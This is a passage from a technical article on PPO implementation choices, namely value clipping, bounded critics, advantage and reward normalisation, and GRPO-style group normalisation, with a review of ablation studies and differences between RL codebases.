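*T1* (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, using the Baselines rule with a limit of 0.2. The reward was the number of automated checks the model passed, divided by 20, and it averaged about 0.35 for much of training. Even if the rule strictly limited each batch's change to 0.2, the critic could move from 0 to 0.35 in two batches, so the rule probably did little to slow it.

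The critic in that run started from weights saved from an earlier warm-up run on different tasks, and the share of variance in returns that it explained levelled off at between 71 and 86 per cent. A critic can therefore be accurate under the rule when returns are small. But *T1* has no comparison run without value clipping, so its results don't show whether the rule helped.

A more direct way to prevent extreme predictions is to restrict the critic's output. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* uses

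V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) × (½ + arctan(z)/π)

where z is the network's unrestricted output, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest possible rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, z = 0 gives a prediction of 0.5, and no value of z can take the prediction outside the range. In a test on 1,460 mathematics problems, an ordinary critic predicted values outside that range and training became unstable, while the bounded critic trained stably. On a larger set of about 40,000 problems, removing the bound slowed learning and lowered the score on a separate mathematics test.

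This bound limits which values the critic can predict but sets no fixed limit on how far a prediction can move per batch. It requires knowing the range of returns, which is easy when a response gets a single score at the end but harder when a robot collects rewards over thousands of steps. The experiments compared it with an unbounded critic but not with the Baselines rule.

Other problems with language-model critics are unrelated to value clipping and would remain if it were turned off. Li and colleagues found that critics trained on the plain squared error gave nearly the same prediction throughout a response, even when the chance of success changed sharply partway through. Training the critic at only three well-separated points in each response reduced this problem and improved the policy.

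### Turning the limit off or setting it

For a new run, the evidence favours turning off the Baselines rule. TorchRL and Stable-Baselines3 leave it off by default. RLlib's PPO settings have no separate switch for its cap, but a very large `vf_clip_param` effectively disables it.

A user who wants to keep a limit can start by recording the value targets in the units the critic is trained on, after any reward scaling. With the Baselines rule, a rough starting point for the limit is the distance the predictions have to cover divided by the number of batches allowed. If targets reach 100 and the critic should reach them within 20 batches, the limit should be at least 5. In TorchRL, setting `clip_value` to True reuses the probability ratio's limit, so the user needs to enter a number instead.

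RLlib's cap applies to the squared error, so the user has to set it above the square of the largest error that the critic should still learn from. According to a comment in RLlib's configuration, users should raise the cap if expected values are large. In the forum thread *PPO Reward Scaling*, a user with a top reward of 1,000 asks what counts as large. The configuration quoted there has a cap of 100,000, so the critic learns only from errors below about 316. If the critic predicts 0 before a reward of 1,000, the cap must be above 1,000,000 for it to learn from that error.

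Counting the samples that produce no gradient shows directly how often either limit takes effect. For RLlib, these are the samples whose squared error is above the cap, and the count is most useful early in training, when the critic's errors are largest. For the Baselines rule, they are the samples where V is outside the allowed range and the clipped prediction has the larger error. This count should be taken on the last pass over a batch, since it is always zero on the first gradient step.

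Raising RLlib's cap lets large errors produce large gradients, which RLlib does not limit by default. Its `grad_clip` setting can limit them without removing the signal from every sample with a large error. But if the policy shares that limit, its update can shrink too, so scaling the rewards first is safer.

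## Normalising advantages

Advantage normalisation is the last of the four steps that affects the policy. For a set of advantages with mean m and standard deviation s, the code replaces each one with

Ã_i = (Â_i − m) / (s + 10⁻⁸)

The small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean m determines which actions the update makes more probable, and dividing by the standard deviation s scales each sample's effect on the update.

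The examples below divide by n when computing s. PyTorch divides by n − 1 by default, which changes the result by less than 1 per cent in a minibatch of 64. For a single sample, PyTorch returns NaN, so Stable-Baselines3 skips normalisation in that case.

### Which samples share a mean

Suppose a batch of eight samples consists of two minibatches, with advantages of 2, 3, 3 and 4 in one and −3, −2, −1 and 2 in the other. The normalised value of the 2 in the first minibatch depends on which samples the code averages over:

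| Samples used | Mean | Standard deviation | The 2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own minibatch | 3 | 0.71 | −1.41 |
| The whole batch | 1 | 2.45 | 0.41 |

PPO makes this action less probable under the first rule and more probable under the second.

According to the ICLR Blog Track, OpenAI's code shuffles the samples into minibatches and normalises advantages within each one. A sample is therefore grouped with different samples in each pass over the batch, and the sign of its normalised advantage can change from one pass to the next. This should do little harm with 64 samples per minibatch. The minibatch mean typically differs from the batch mean by about an eighth of the advantages' standard deviation. If the advantages follow a bell curve, only about 10 per cent of them lie that close to the batch mean, and their normalised values are small anyway.

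In language-model training, the model can write several answers to the same prompt, so advantages can also be normalised within each prompt's group instead of over the whole batch. Suppose the eight numbers are scores for four answers to each of two prompts. The 2 becomes −1.41 when normalised within its group, because it is the lowest score for its prompt, but 0.41 when normalised over the whole batch, because the answers to the other prompt scored lower.

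Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which resembles PPO but has no critic, normalises the rewards within each group of answers and gives every token in an answer the resulting value as its advantage. PPO subtracts the critic's prediction for each state before normalising, which should remove much of the difference between easy and hard prompts. Results from experiments on GRPO may therefore not apply to PPO.

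ProtoMotions, NVIDIA's code for training simulated characters, can normalise advantages using moving averages of the mean and standard deviation. ALF, a reinforcement-learning library, has a separate setting that clips advantages to a fixed range.

### Why the scale of the rewards cancels

Multiply every reward by a positive constant w, and suppose that the critic's predictions also become w times as large. Each temporal-difference residual is then

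w r_t + γ w V(s_{t+1}) − w V(s_t) = w δ_t

GAE adds up these residuals with weights that depend only on γ and λ, so every advantage becomes wÂ_t. The mean becomes wm and the standard deviation ws, which gives

(wÂ_t − wm) / (ws) = (Â_t − m) / s

The policy loss therefore receives the same numbers whether a success is worth 1 or 1,000. The constant 10⁻⁸ matters only if s is close to that size.

*ppo norm* (2023), a blog post on language-model training, derives this for λ = 1 and notes that it extends to GAE. It also argues that normalising rewards is unnecessary because other settings can produce the same effect. For example, the value loss grows by a factor of w², which a smaller value-loss coefficient can offset.

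The argument holds only if every part of the reward is scaled by the same factor. Language-model trainers usually subtract a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. If an answer scores 2 and its penalty is 1, multiplying only the score by 10 gives 20 − 1, and the penalty has little effect. The post therefore rescales the penalty coefficient too.

Adding a constant to the rewards is harder to undo. The post quotes the whitening function from TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, which can divide rewards by their standard deviation s while keeping their mean m. This turns a reward r into r/s + m(1 − 1/s), so every token receives the same extra amount. The post argues that the critic can learn to predict the total of these extras. But the critic can only predict an answer's expected length, so if the answer is longer or shorter than expected, the difference in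 the total stays in the advantage.

Suppose answers have 100 tokens and each earns a reward of 1 on its last token. Then m = 0.01 and s = 0.0995, so the final reward becomes about 10 and every token gets an extra −0.10. With γ = 1, an answer that runs 100 tokens longer than expected loses about 10 points, about as much as it gains from the final reward. Reward whitening can therefore change which answers training reinforces, even with advantage normalisation.

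### How the scale still reaches the policy

The cancellation assumes that the critic's predictions scale with the rewards, which takes time to learn. In the three-step episode from the introduction, halving the rewards without changing the critic made all three advantages negative. Normalisation gives:

| | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.45 | −1.39 | 0.94 |
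| Rewards and predictions halved | 0.45 | −1.39 | 0.94 |
| Only the rewards halved | 0.08 | −1.26 | 1.18 |

Subtracting the mean removes the error that the three actions have in common, but the first action still loses most of its advantage. A critic with larger targets also takes longer to reach them, because Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, however large the gradient is. Value clipping can slow the critic further, because the clipping range is fixed and does not grow with the targets.

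If the policy and critic share layers, the value loss also changes the policy's weights. With the same starting weights, targets 100 times larger produce a value gradient roughly 100 times larger, while normalising the advantages keeps the policy gradient at its usual size. According to Ray, users must tune the value-loss coefficient when layers are shared. *PPO Implementation*, a set of notes on the algorithm, reports that separate networks do clearly better in simple environments, and suggests that this is probably because the two objectives compete when layers are shared.

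Gradient clipping links the policy and critic networks even if they share no layers, because OpenAI's code computes one norm over all the gradients. In the earlier example, where the critic's gradient was 50, clipping reduced the policy's gradient from 0.3 to 0.003. Adam divides each gradient by a running measure of its size, so it would undo a constant reduction. But the reduction varies, so minibatches in which the critic makes large errors contribute less to the policy's training.

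Adam also has a small constant in its denominator. PPO uses 10⁻⁵, whereas PyTorch's default is 10⁻⁸. According to an ICLR Blog Track post, the original paper doesn't mention PPO's value. If the policy has 10,000 weights, a gradient norm of 0.003 is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per weight, and the constant reduces each step to about 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent, of its full size. At the original norm of 0.3, each step would be above 99 per cent of its full size.

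Reward clipping is sensitive to scale if the code doesn't divide by σ_t first. With a limit of 10, rewards of 1 and 20 become 1 and 10. If the user multiplies both by 0.1 beforehand, they become 0.1 and 2, and the larger is still 20 times the smaller. With running reward scaling, multiplying the rewards beforehand doesn't change which ones are clipped, because σ_t grows or shrinks with them.

PyTorch's *Debugging RL* suggests changing the magnitude of the rewards if the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, converges too quickly or slowly. Without advantage normalisation, larger rewards strengthen the policy gradient relative to the entropy bonus, a term in the loss that favours random actions. With normalisation, that balance no longer depends directly on the reward scale, so changing the entropy bonus's coefficient is a more reliable way to adjust it.

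### Should the value loss use normalised advantages too?

CleanRL's PPO code uses the same learning rate for the policy and the critic. The policy loss uses normalised advantages, but the value loss uses unnormalised targets. If a task gave up to 1,000 points per step and nothing scaled the rewards, the value loss could be many thousands of times larger than the policy loss. An advantage is also the critic's error on its target when the data is collected, so it might seem sensible to normalise the errors in the value loss as well.

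Subtracting the mean from the prediction errors would stop the critic from learning the overall level of the returns. If every target is 500 and every prediction is 0, every error is 500, so subtracting the mean leaves errors of zero and the critic learns nothing.

Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean would avoid this, but it amounts to a value-loss coefficient that changes from batch to batch. With separate policy and value networks, Adam largely cancels this factor unless gradients are clipped. It also wouldn't help with the other difficulty, that the critic has to output very large numbers. Reward scaling and Pop-Art do help with that.

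### What normalisation costs near convergence

Normalisation removes the overall size of the advantages, which may carry information. Advantages of ±1 and ±2 have a standard deviation of 1.58, so they become ±0.63 and ±1.26. Advantages of ±0.01 and ±0.02 become the same numbers.

Early in training, an advantage of 2 may separate a robot that stays upright from one that falls. Near convergence, the advantages of the remaining choices may differ by less than 0.001, while errors in the critic add noise of about 0.01. Normalisation enlarges that noise about a hundredfold, so the policy receives a signal as large as it did early in training, but most of it is random.

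The constant in the denominator is too small to prevent this. TRL's function adds 10⁻⁸ to the variance, under the square root, which has more effect than the usual method of adding it to s. If s is 10⁻⁵, TRL's method reduces the normalised advantages to about a tenth of their usual size, whereas the usual method reduces them by only 0.1 per cent. But noise of 0.01 is too large for either method to make much difference.

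A better safeguard is to use a divisor that shrinks large advantages but doesn't enlarge small ones. The percentile scaling that Sullivan and colleagues tested does this, but its threshold of 1 is in the units of the reward, so the result still depends partly on the reward's scale.

Removing advantage normalisation doesn't guarantee small updates, because Adam also rescales gradients. It divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, which with the usual settings covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. If the advantages become 100 times smaller and stay that way, this divisor eventually shrinks too, which restores much of the step size. A falling learning rate limits late updates more directly. OpenAI's code reduces the learning rate linearly to zero, from 0.0003 for simulated robots and from 0.00025 for Atari.

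Subtracting the mean can also change the sign of an advantage. Suppose a language model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the critic predicts 0.9 for a particular prompt. A correct answer then has an advantage of 0.1. If the mean advantage in the batch is 0.15, normalisation makes that advantage negative, and PPO lowers the probability of a correct answer.

But subtracting the batch mean can also correct for an error in the critic. True advantages average zero in every state under the policy that collected the data, so a mean far from zero usually indicates that the critic's predictions are too high or too low overall. In the episode with halved rewards, subtracting the mean kept the advantages from all being negative.

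### Removing it from PPO with a critic

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* provides the most direct recent evidence for removing the step. The test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already solve at least some of the time. A sound method should reach nearly full reward on such a set, so failure would point to a fault in the optimisation. Each of the 1,500 iterations used 1,024 answers and four gradient steps. The score on AIME 2025, competition problems outside the training data, showed whether the model was overfitting.

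The researchers changed one component at a time and kept each improvement. Before removing advantage normalisation, they had bounded the critic's predictions, trained the critic on the final reward, and replaced PPO's limit on the probability ratio with a limit on the change in probability. Removing normalisation left the training reward about the same but reduced the decline on AIME. The raw advantages stayed small, while the range of the normalised ones grew as the policy approached full reward.

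Simple arithmetic can explain that growth. If the critic predicts the average success rate for every answer, the normalised advantage of a wrong answer depends only on the share of answers that are wrong:

| Share of wrong answers | Raw advantage of a wrong answer | Normalised advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10% | −0.9 | −3 |
| 1% | −0.99 | −9.9 |
| 0.1% | −0.999 | −31.6 |

As failures become rarer, normalisation makes each one push the policy much harder, although its raw advantage hardly changes after the first few rows. An answer marked wrong might be a marking error, and normalisation would then give that error great weight.

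Removing normalisation brought only modest gains on the set of about 40,000 problems, less than in the small test. The researchers started from a version that worked well and put normalisation back. The size of the advantages grew again, though less than in the small test. They suggest that training had not yet converged, which fits the idea that normalisation does harm mostly at the end of training. They still recommend removing it by default.

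Their experiments with 30-billion-parameter models don't isolate the effect of advantage normalisation. The baseline used it but also left the critic's predictions unbounded, and either difference could account for its worse results.

### Dividing by the standard deviation within a group

The other recent studies concern methods that have no critic and normalise rewards directly. Subtracting a group's mean reward takes the place of the critic, so the usual question is whether to divide by the group's standard deviation as well.

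Dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose a model gives eight answers to each of two prompts, and four are correct for the first and seven for the second. Without division, the absolute advantages add up to 4 for the first prompt and 1.75 for the second, so the second has 44 per cent as much weight as the first. With division, the totals are 8 and 5.3, and the second has 66 per cent as much weight.

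Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested advantage normalisation on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used PPO's clipped loss without a critic, with 128 prompts per batch and eight answers per prompt. They trained on an easy set and a hard set, each with 5,000 mathematics problems, and evaluated the models on six mathematics benchmarks.

On the easy set, the models soon gave nearly uniform answers, the standard deviation of the rewards fell, and dividing by it made training less stable. Leaving out the division improved accuracy. On the hard set, rewards stayed varied and the division made little difference. The exact baseline in this comparison is somewhat unclear because the mean is described as batch-level, but the formula averages over the answers to one prompt.

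Liu and colleagues then kept the group mean and found that dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch worked better than dividing by that of the group. This makes sense if tiny divisors are the problem, because a group of eight answers often has nearly identical rewards, while a batch of 128 prompts is unlikely to.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found a large effect on a smaller model. Their task, Countdown, asks for an arithmetic expression that combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. A correctly formatted answer earns 0.1, and a correct expression earns another 0.9. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and measured average accuracy over 32 answers per problem:

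| Model size | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The caption to these results says that normalisation generally hurts, but the larger model did slightly better with it.

The smaller model's early training suggests a cause. At first it could earn only the formatting reward, so every reward was either 0 or 0.1. If one answer in a group of four is well formatted, the standard deviation of the group's rewards is 0.05 (with n − 1 in the formula), and dividing by it makes the advantages 20 times larger. Answers then became much longer and the reward stalled.

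To find out which updates made the answers longer, Park and colleagues trained once with only the positive advantages and once with only the negative ones. Training with the negative advantages alone reproduced the increase in length. They attribute this to large negative updates, which lower the probability of every token in a bad answer, including the one that ends it, so the model keeps writing. They saw the same increase with a Llama model.

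They also replaced GRPO with PPO, with one run per model size. The 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81, and the smallest model learned only to format its answers. This is weak evidence about normalisation, because PPO computes advantages in an entirely different way.

The case against dividing by the standard deviation is stronger when rewards have many possible values. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scores answers between 0 and 1 for writing quality and following instructions. It points out that rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 show a much larger difference in quality than rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both sets into −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

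Their alternative subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed 6, which gives ±3 for the wide set and ±0.3 for the narrow one. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, with 16 answers per prompt, the two methods performed alike at first. The model trained with the fixed factor then improved faster and peaked higher, both in training reward and on a separate test of instruction-following. Weng and colleagues describe this as a diagnostic run rather than a main result, and the model that scored the answers was different from the one in their main experiments. Someone also has to choose the factor, and a good value depends on the scale of the rewards.

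### Why it mattered little in control tasks

According to the ICLR Blog Track, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, a large study of simulated robots, found that normalising advantages per minibatch made little difference to performance. This does not necessarily conflict with the newer results.

Adam already cancels much of any constant factor in the policy gradient. The robot study also normalised the critic's targets by default, so its advantages were probably never extremely large or small. Under those conditions, dividing by s has little further effect.

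Robot tasks also rarely produce the nearly uniform rewards that cause trouble. A walking robot gets a different reward at each step, and its random actions keep the outcomes varied even late in training, whereas a language model that solves every problem in its training set gets the same reward each time. The hard problems used by Liu and colleagues are closer to the robot tasks in this respect, and the choice hardly mattered there either.

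The size of the set also affects how steady the standard deviation is. A minibatch of robot experience mixes dozens of different states, so its standard deviation is fairly steady, but a group of four answers can have a standard deviation near zero by chance.

If these explanations are right, normalisation should start to hurt a robot policy that has almost stopped improving, especially with a constant learning rate. Comparing runs with and without normalisation would test this, provided they continued well past the point where the return levels off.

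### What logged advantages show

Normalised advantages have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, or very nearly, so plotting either one doesn't show progress. A flat policy loss is also normal, whether or not the return is improving. On the first gradient step, every probability ratio is 1, so with normalisation per minibatch the loss is minus the mean of the normalised advantages, which is zero. CleanRL logs the policy loss as `losses/policy_loss`, next to the episodic return.

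The largest absolute value can still be useful, because a rise from 3 to 30 means that a few samples now dominate the update, as in the example with rare wrong answers.

Raw advantages carry more information than normalised ones, but they don't measure progress either. Their mean mainly shows whether the critic's predictions are too low or too high. It is often positive while the agent improves faster than the critic's predictions adjust, and returns to zero once they have adjusted.

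The raw standard deviation of the advantages can fall because the policy has converged, the critic has become more accurate, or the reward scale has changed. For instance, if σ_t doubles from 2 to 4, a logged standard deviation of 1 becomes 0.5, although it is still 2 in the environment's units. The standard deviation is also small when the policy almost always fails. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the critic predicts the average success rate, it is 0.22 at success rates of both 5 and 95 per cent.

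Many logs don't include the raw advantages, but their variance can be calculated from the explained variance and the variance of the value targets. CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 compute the explained variance from the value predictions made during data collection, and each target minus its prediction is the raw advantage. The explained variance is therefore 1 − Var(Â)/Var(target). If the explained variance is 0.9 and the targets have a variance of 4, the raw advantages have a variance of 0.4.

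A high explained variance doesn't prove that the critic is accurate, because with λ below 1 the targets contain the critic's own predictions. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* reports that explained variance against such targets quickly approached 1 with λ = 0.99 while training remained unstable. For the same reason, raw advantages can be small even when the critic is inaccurate. Comparing the critic's predictions with the actual discounted returns of finished episodes avoids this problem. The raw episode return remains the better measure of whether the agent is improving.

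## What the ablation studies measured

An ablation study removes part of a system and measures how performance changes. For PPO, researchers train agents with and without a step, such as reward clipping, and compare their raw returns. Two agents with identical settings can get very different returns by chance, so each version needs several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices.

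Ablations on simulated robots show that adding all of PPO's extra steps together raises returns considerably. There is much less evidence for each reward step on its own, and none of the studies below removed the ±10 limit while leaving reward scaling in place.

### Four steps in sixteen combinations

Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power to test only four of the nine extra steps separately: value clipping, reward scaling, the network's initial weights and a learning rate that falls during training. They trained all 16 on/off combinations of these steps on two simulated robots, Humanoid and Walker2d, with five seeds at each learning rate in a grid. For each combination, they kept the learning rate with the best average return, which left 16 × 5 = 80 agents per robot.

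To judge each step, the study compared the histogram of final returns for the 40 agents that used it with the histogram for the 40 that didn't. All 80 agents therefore count towards the result for each of the four steps. Changing one step at a time from a fixed baseline would have left only five agents per version.

Only reward scaling, weight initialisation and learning rate annealing had a significant effect, and the highest returns in the search required all three.

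The histograms don't show whether the effect of one step depends on another. For example, reward scaling might help mainly when value clipping is on, because a clipped critic is slow to reach large unscaled returns. Splitting the 80 agents into four groups of 20, according to whether each of these two steps was on or off, would test this.

### PPO and TRPO with and without the extra steps

The second experiment asked whether PPO's advantage over an older algorithm came from the algorithm or from the extra steps. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) limits how far the policy can move in each update. It measures the move by the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and PPO's clipped ratio was meant as a simpler substitute. Engstrom and colleagues ran both algorithms with and without the extra steps, and trained at least 80 agents for each estimate. The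 brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals for the mean return:

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 [3,157–3,426] | 2,513 [2,391–2,632] | 806 [785–827] |
| Stripped PPO | 2,735 [2,602–2,866] | 2,142 [2,008–2,279] | 674 [656–695] |
| TRPO | 2,791 [2,709–2,873] | 2,043 [1,948–2,136] | 586 [576–596] |
| TRPO with extra steps | 3,050 [2,976–3,126] | 2,466 [2,381–2,549] | 1,030 [979–1,083] |
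| Effect of algorithm (AAI) | 242 | 99 | 224 |
| Effect of extra steps (ACLI) | 557 | 421 | 444 |

The extra steps raised PPO's return by 17 to 20 per cent on all three robots. On Walker2d, PPO with the extra steps beat TRPO by 501 points, but PPO without them was 56 points behind TRPO. The gain usually credited to PPO over TRPO therefore came largely from the extra steps.

The last two rows summarise the table. The "average algorithmic improvement" (AAI) is the effect of switching algorithms, and the "average code-level improvement" (ACLI) is the effect of adding the steps:

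AAI = max( |PPO − TRPO with steps| , |stripped PPO − TRPO| )

ACLI = max( |PPO − stripped PPO| , |TRPO with steps − TRPO| )

Despite their names, AAI and ACLI are both maximums. For Walker2d, AAI is the larger of 242 and 56, and ACLI is the larger of 557 and 259. Averaging each pair instead gives 149 and 408, so the steps still matter more than the algorithm, as they do for the other two robots. Because the metrics use absolute values, they also don't show which algorithm scored higher. PPO beat TRPO with the extra steps by 242 points on Walker2d but trailed it by 224 on Humanoid.

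The comparison slightly favours TRPO with extra steps, because the researchers searched for its best combination of steps but used OpenAI's standard set for PPO. They also gave TRPO a new schedule for its KL limit, as a counterpart to PPO's falling learning rate. This tuning may account for some of the 76 per cent gain on Humanoid.

### What the table leaves open about rewards

Stripped PPO lacks reward scaling, reward clipping and value clipping, as well as observation normalisation, the special initial weights and the falling learning rate. The gain of 557 points on Walker2d is the effect of all the omitted steps together, and could come mostly from steps that have nothing to do with rewards.

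The only direct information about the reward limit comes from a version of PPO without ratio clipping, for which Engstrom and colleagues also searched over the extra steps. The selected limits were 30 for Walker2d, 2.5 for Hopper and 10 for Humanoid. These values show no pattern across the three robots, so they give little reason to prefer any particular limit. For Walker2d and Hopper, the selected scaling was labelled "rewards" instead of "returns", which suggests that it divided by the standard deviation of single rewards.

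This version scored 2,867, 2,371 and 831, so it beat stripped PPO on every robot and roughly matched full PPO on Humanoid. That seems to conflict with the 2017 PPO paper, in which removing the clip ruined performance. The learning rate may explain much of the difference, because the search gave the policy a rate five to eight times smaller than full PPO's, and smaller steps can partly substitute for the clip.

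Stripped PPO also needed a smaller policy learning rate than full PPO. The rate was 0.0001 instead of 0.0004 on Walker2d, and a little over half of full PPO's on the other two robots. An ablation that kept 0.0004 throughout would have measured the effect of removing the extra steps together with the harm from an unsuitable learning rate.

### A second test of the bundle

Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*, proposed a rival to both algorithms and ran all three in stripped and loaded forms. The loaded form adds value clipping, reward and observation normalisation, the special initial weights and a falling learning rate. The version with published scores also adds GAE with λ = 0.95, while the stripped form uses λ = 1, so this bundle is larger than the one in the previous study. Each score is the average of five runs of 10 million steps:

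| | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, stripped | 1,281 | 424 | 617 | −40 | 448 |
| PPO, loaded | 2,051 | 1,490 | 2,041 | 59 | 529 |
| TRPO, stripped | 2,382 | 2,454 | 1,726 | 1,716 | 449 |
| TRPO, loaded | 1,979 | 4,473 | 3,751 | 4,682 | 4,414 |

Across six tasks and three algorithms, the version with the added steps had the higher average in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception was TRPO on Hopper, where the confidence intervals overlap. This supports the finding that the steps help as a group and help algorithms other than PPO.

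These scores don't support the claim that the steps matter more than the algorithm. The same two metrics give 2,983 for the algorithm and 2,019 for the steps on Walker2d, and 1,101 and 770 on Hopper. On Humanoid the two are nearly equal, at 3,885 and 3,965.

However, these PPO scores are suspiciously low. Loaded PPO reached 1,490 on Walker2d, less than half the score Engstrom and colleagues measured. On Ant it reached about 1,000 after a million steps and then fell to 59. Tomar and colleagues used the settings from the 2017 paper without retuning them for runs of this length, so the gap between the algorithms may partly reflect poor settings for PPO.

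Their confidence intervals are also too narrow. They multiply the standard error by 1.96, which suits large samples, but the usual multiplier for five runs is 2.78. Loaded PPO averaged 2,041 on HalfCheetah, and its interval should be about ±1,870 instead of ±1,319.

### A much larger study without reward scaling

*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* tested more than 50 design choices by training over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. Reward scaling and reward clipping were not among the choices, but the study is still useful because it tested a technique closely related to reward scaling and its design avoids some of the problems above.

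The researchers sorted the choices into eight groups, such as network architecture or normalisation, and varied one group at a time. For the normalisation group, they drew 2,000 random combinations for each of five robots and trained each combination with three seeds, for a total of 30,000 agents. Every combination also had a random learning rate from 0.00003 to 0.001. They kept the other settings close to OpenAI's defaults because varying everything at once produced agents that hardly learned.

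Each agent's score was its average raw return over all of training, measured in evaluations of 100 episodes every 100,000 steps. Both fast learning and a high final return therefore raised the score. Each combination's score was the median across its three seeds.

To judge a step, the researchers compared the 95th percentile score of the combinations that used it, about 1,000 per robot, with that of the combinations that didn't. The 95th percentile is roughly the best score to expect from trying 20 random settings, so this compares reasonably well-tuned agents.

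Observation normalisation, which subtracts a running mean from each input and divides by a running standard deviation, was crucial on every robot except Hopper. Since it was part of both bundles above, it could account for much of their benefit. The initial weights also mattered a great deal. Making the initial weights of the policy's last layer smaller raised performance on Humanoid by 66 per cent. Gradient clipping helped slightly, whatever its limit, and a falling learning rate brought clear gains only on Ant.

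The relative of reward scaling is value normalisation. As in Pop-Art, the critic learns normalised targets and the rewards stay unchanged. The results varied widely:

| Robot | Effect of value normalisation |
|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Humanoid | Crucial for good performance |
| Hopper, Ant | Slight improvement |
| Walker2d | Significant harm |

The researchers suspected that the scale of the targets changes how fast the critic learns, but were not sure why it mattered so much.

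The harm on Walker2d is surprising because reward scaling had helped there in the 16-combination experiment. The researchers suggest value clipping as one explanation, since half of the agents in that experiment used it and they turned it off for this test. If scaling helps mostly by keeping value targets close enough for a clipped critic to reach, that benefit would disappear without clipping.

Short data segments are another possible reason. This study ran 256 environments in parallel and collected 2,048 steps per batch, so each environment contributed only eight consecutive steps before the code used the critic's prediction to estimate the rest of the return. A common setup for robots collects 2,048 consecutive steps from one environment. With such short segments, errors in the critic affect nearly every advantage, which could make the scale of its targets matter more than usual.

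### Why the same algorithm scores differently elsewhere

Ablations compare versions within one codebase. Comparing scores from different codebases, or from two versions of one codebase, is much riskier. The ICLR Blog Track post lists scores for OpenAI's `ppo2` from benchmarks in August and October 2018 and from its last version, of January 2020:

| `ppo2` version | Breakout | Pong | BeamRider | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
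|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 benchmarks | 114 | 13.7 | 1,299 | 2,316 | 3,425 | 1,669 |
| Last version | 409 | 20.6 | 2,628 | 2,449 | 3,142 | 2,149 |

The Atari scores rose sharply, while the robot scores changed much less. Part of the gap in Breakout could come from logging rewards after a wrapper has changed them, rather than from the effect of reward handling on learning. Atari agents learn from the sign of the reward, but bricks in Breakout are worth up to 7 points, so a log of signs would show a lower score. A log that counted each of the five lives as an episode would also show a lower score.

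Neither explanation works for Pong. Every point is worth +1 or −1, so taking the sign of the reward changes nothing, and the game has no lives. The Pong score still rose from 13.7 to 20.6, close to the maximum of 21. Something other than reward handling must have differed, and it probably affected Breakout too.

By default, `ppo2` runs one parallel environment per processor, so the same command can train differently on two machines. With 128 steps per environment, 8 environments give batches of 1,024 steps and 32 give batches of 4,096. The code takes the same number of gradient steps per batch, so the machine with 32 environments takes only a quarter as many over the whole run.

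How the code handles the game also matters. Breakout doesn't start until the player presses the fire button, and OpenAI's code has a wrapper that presses it automatically. Another step divides pixel values by 255, and the ICLR Blog Track post reports that without it the policy changed enormously in the first update. Differences in training length or in how the benchmark averaged episodes could also contribute. Running both versions on one machine with the same settings would separate these causes from changes in the code.

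Codebases that follow the last version closely do reproduce its score. Stable-Baselines3 reports 398 on Breakout and CleanRL about 402.

### Testing whether implementations are interchangeable

Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared five PPO implementations in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*. They trained each with the same settings on 56 Atari games, with five runs per game, and counted how many runs beat a professional human tester. Half of the runs did with Baselines, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL, compared with fewer than 15 per cent with RLlib and Tianshou.

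Tianshou's developers traced their library's result to a misleading code example. This fits Tianshou's own benchmark, in which its PPO scores about 400 on Breakout. The cause of RLlib's result is still unclear. One possible cause is its cap on the critic's squared error, but that would need a test.

Averaged over all 56 games, the three stronger implementations performed about equally well, but their average returns differed significantly in nine games. The largest gap was in Atlantis, where Baselines averaged 2.1 million points and the other two about 0.9 million.

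That gap arose because Baselines allowed episodes to run past 108,000 frames, while the other two ended them there. After Hundal and colleagues set the same limit in Baselines, its average fell to 0.85 million, and the differences in Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis were no longer significant. An agent that rarely dies keeps scoring for as long as the episode lasts, so a longer limit can raise the raw return even if the agent plays no better.

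They also turned off gradient clipping in all three implementations and gradient averaging in Baselines, but the differences remained. Developers of Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL suggested value clipping and the handling of time limits as causes of the other six differences.

Some of those six results may be due to chance. With 56 tests at the 5 per cent level, about three would come out significant even if the implementations were identical. Only Chopper Command remains significant at a stricter threshold that allows for the number of tests (0.05/56, or about 0.0009). In that game the corrected Baselines scored 914, while the other two implementations scored 5,519 and 6,057.

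An earlier study by other researchers had found that unscaled rewards worked best on HalfCheetah for Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), another algorithm for continuous actions. Hundal and colleagues repeated the test with Stable-Baselines3's version of DDPG and found that none of the three reward scales was clearly best. A conclusion about reward scale may therefore not hold in another codebase. But each scale had only five runs, so the new test could also have missed a real difference.

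### How many seeds a comparison needs

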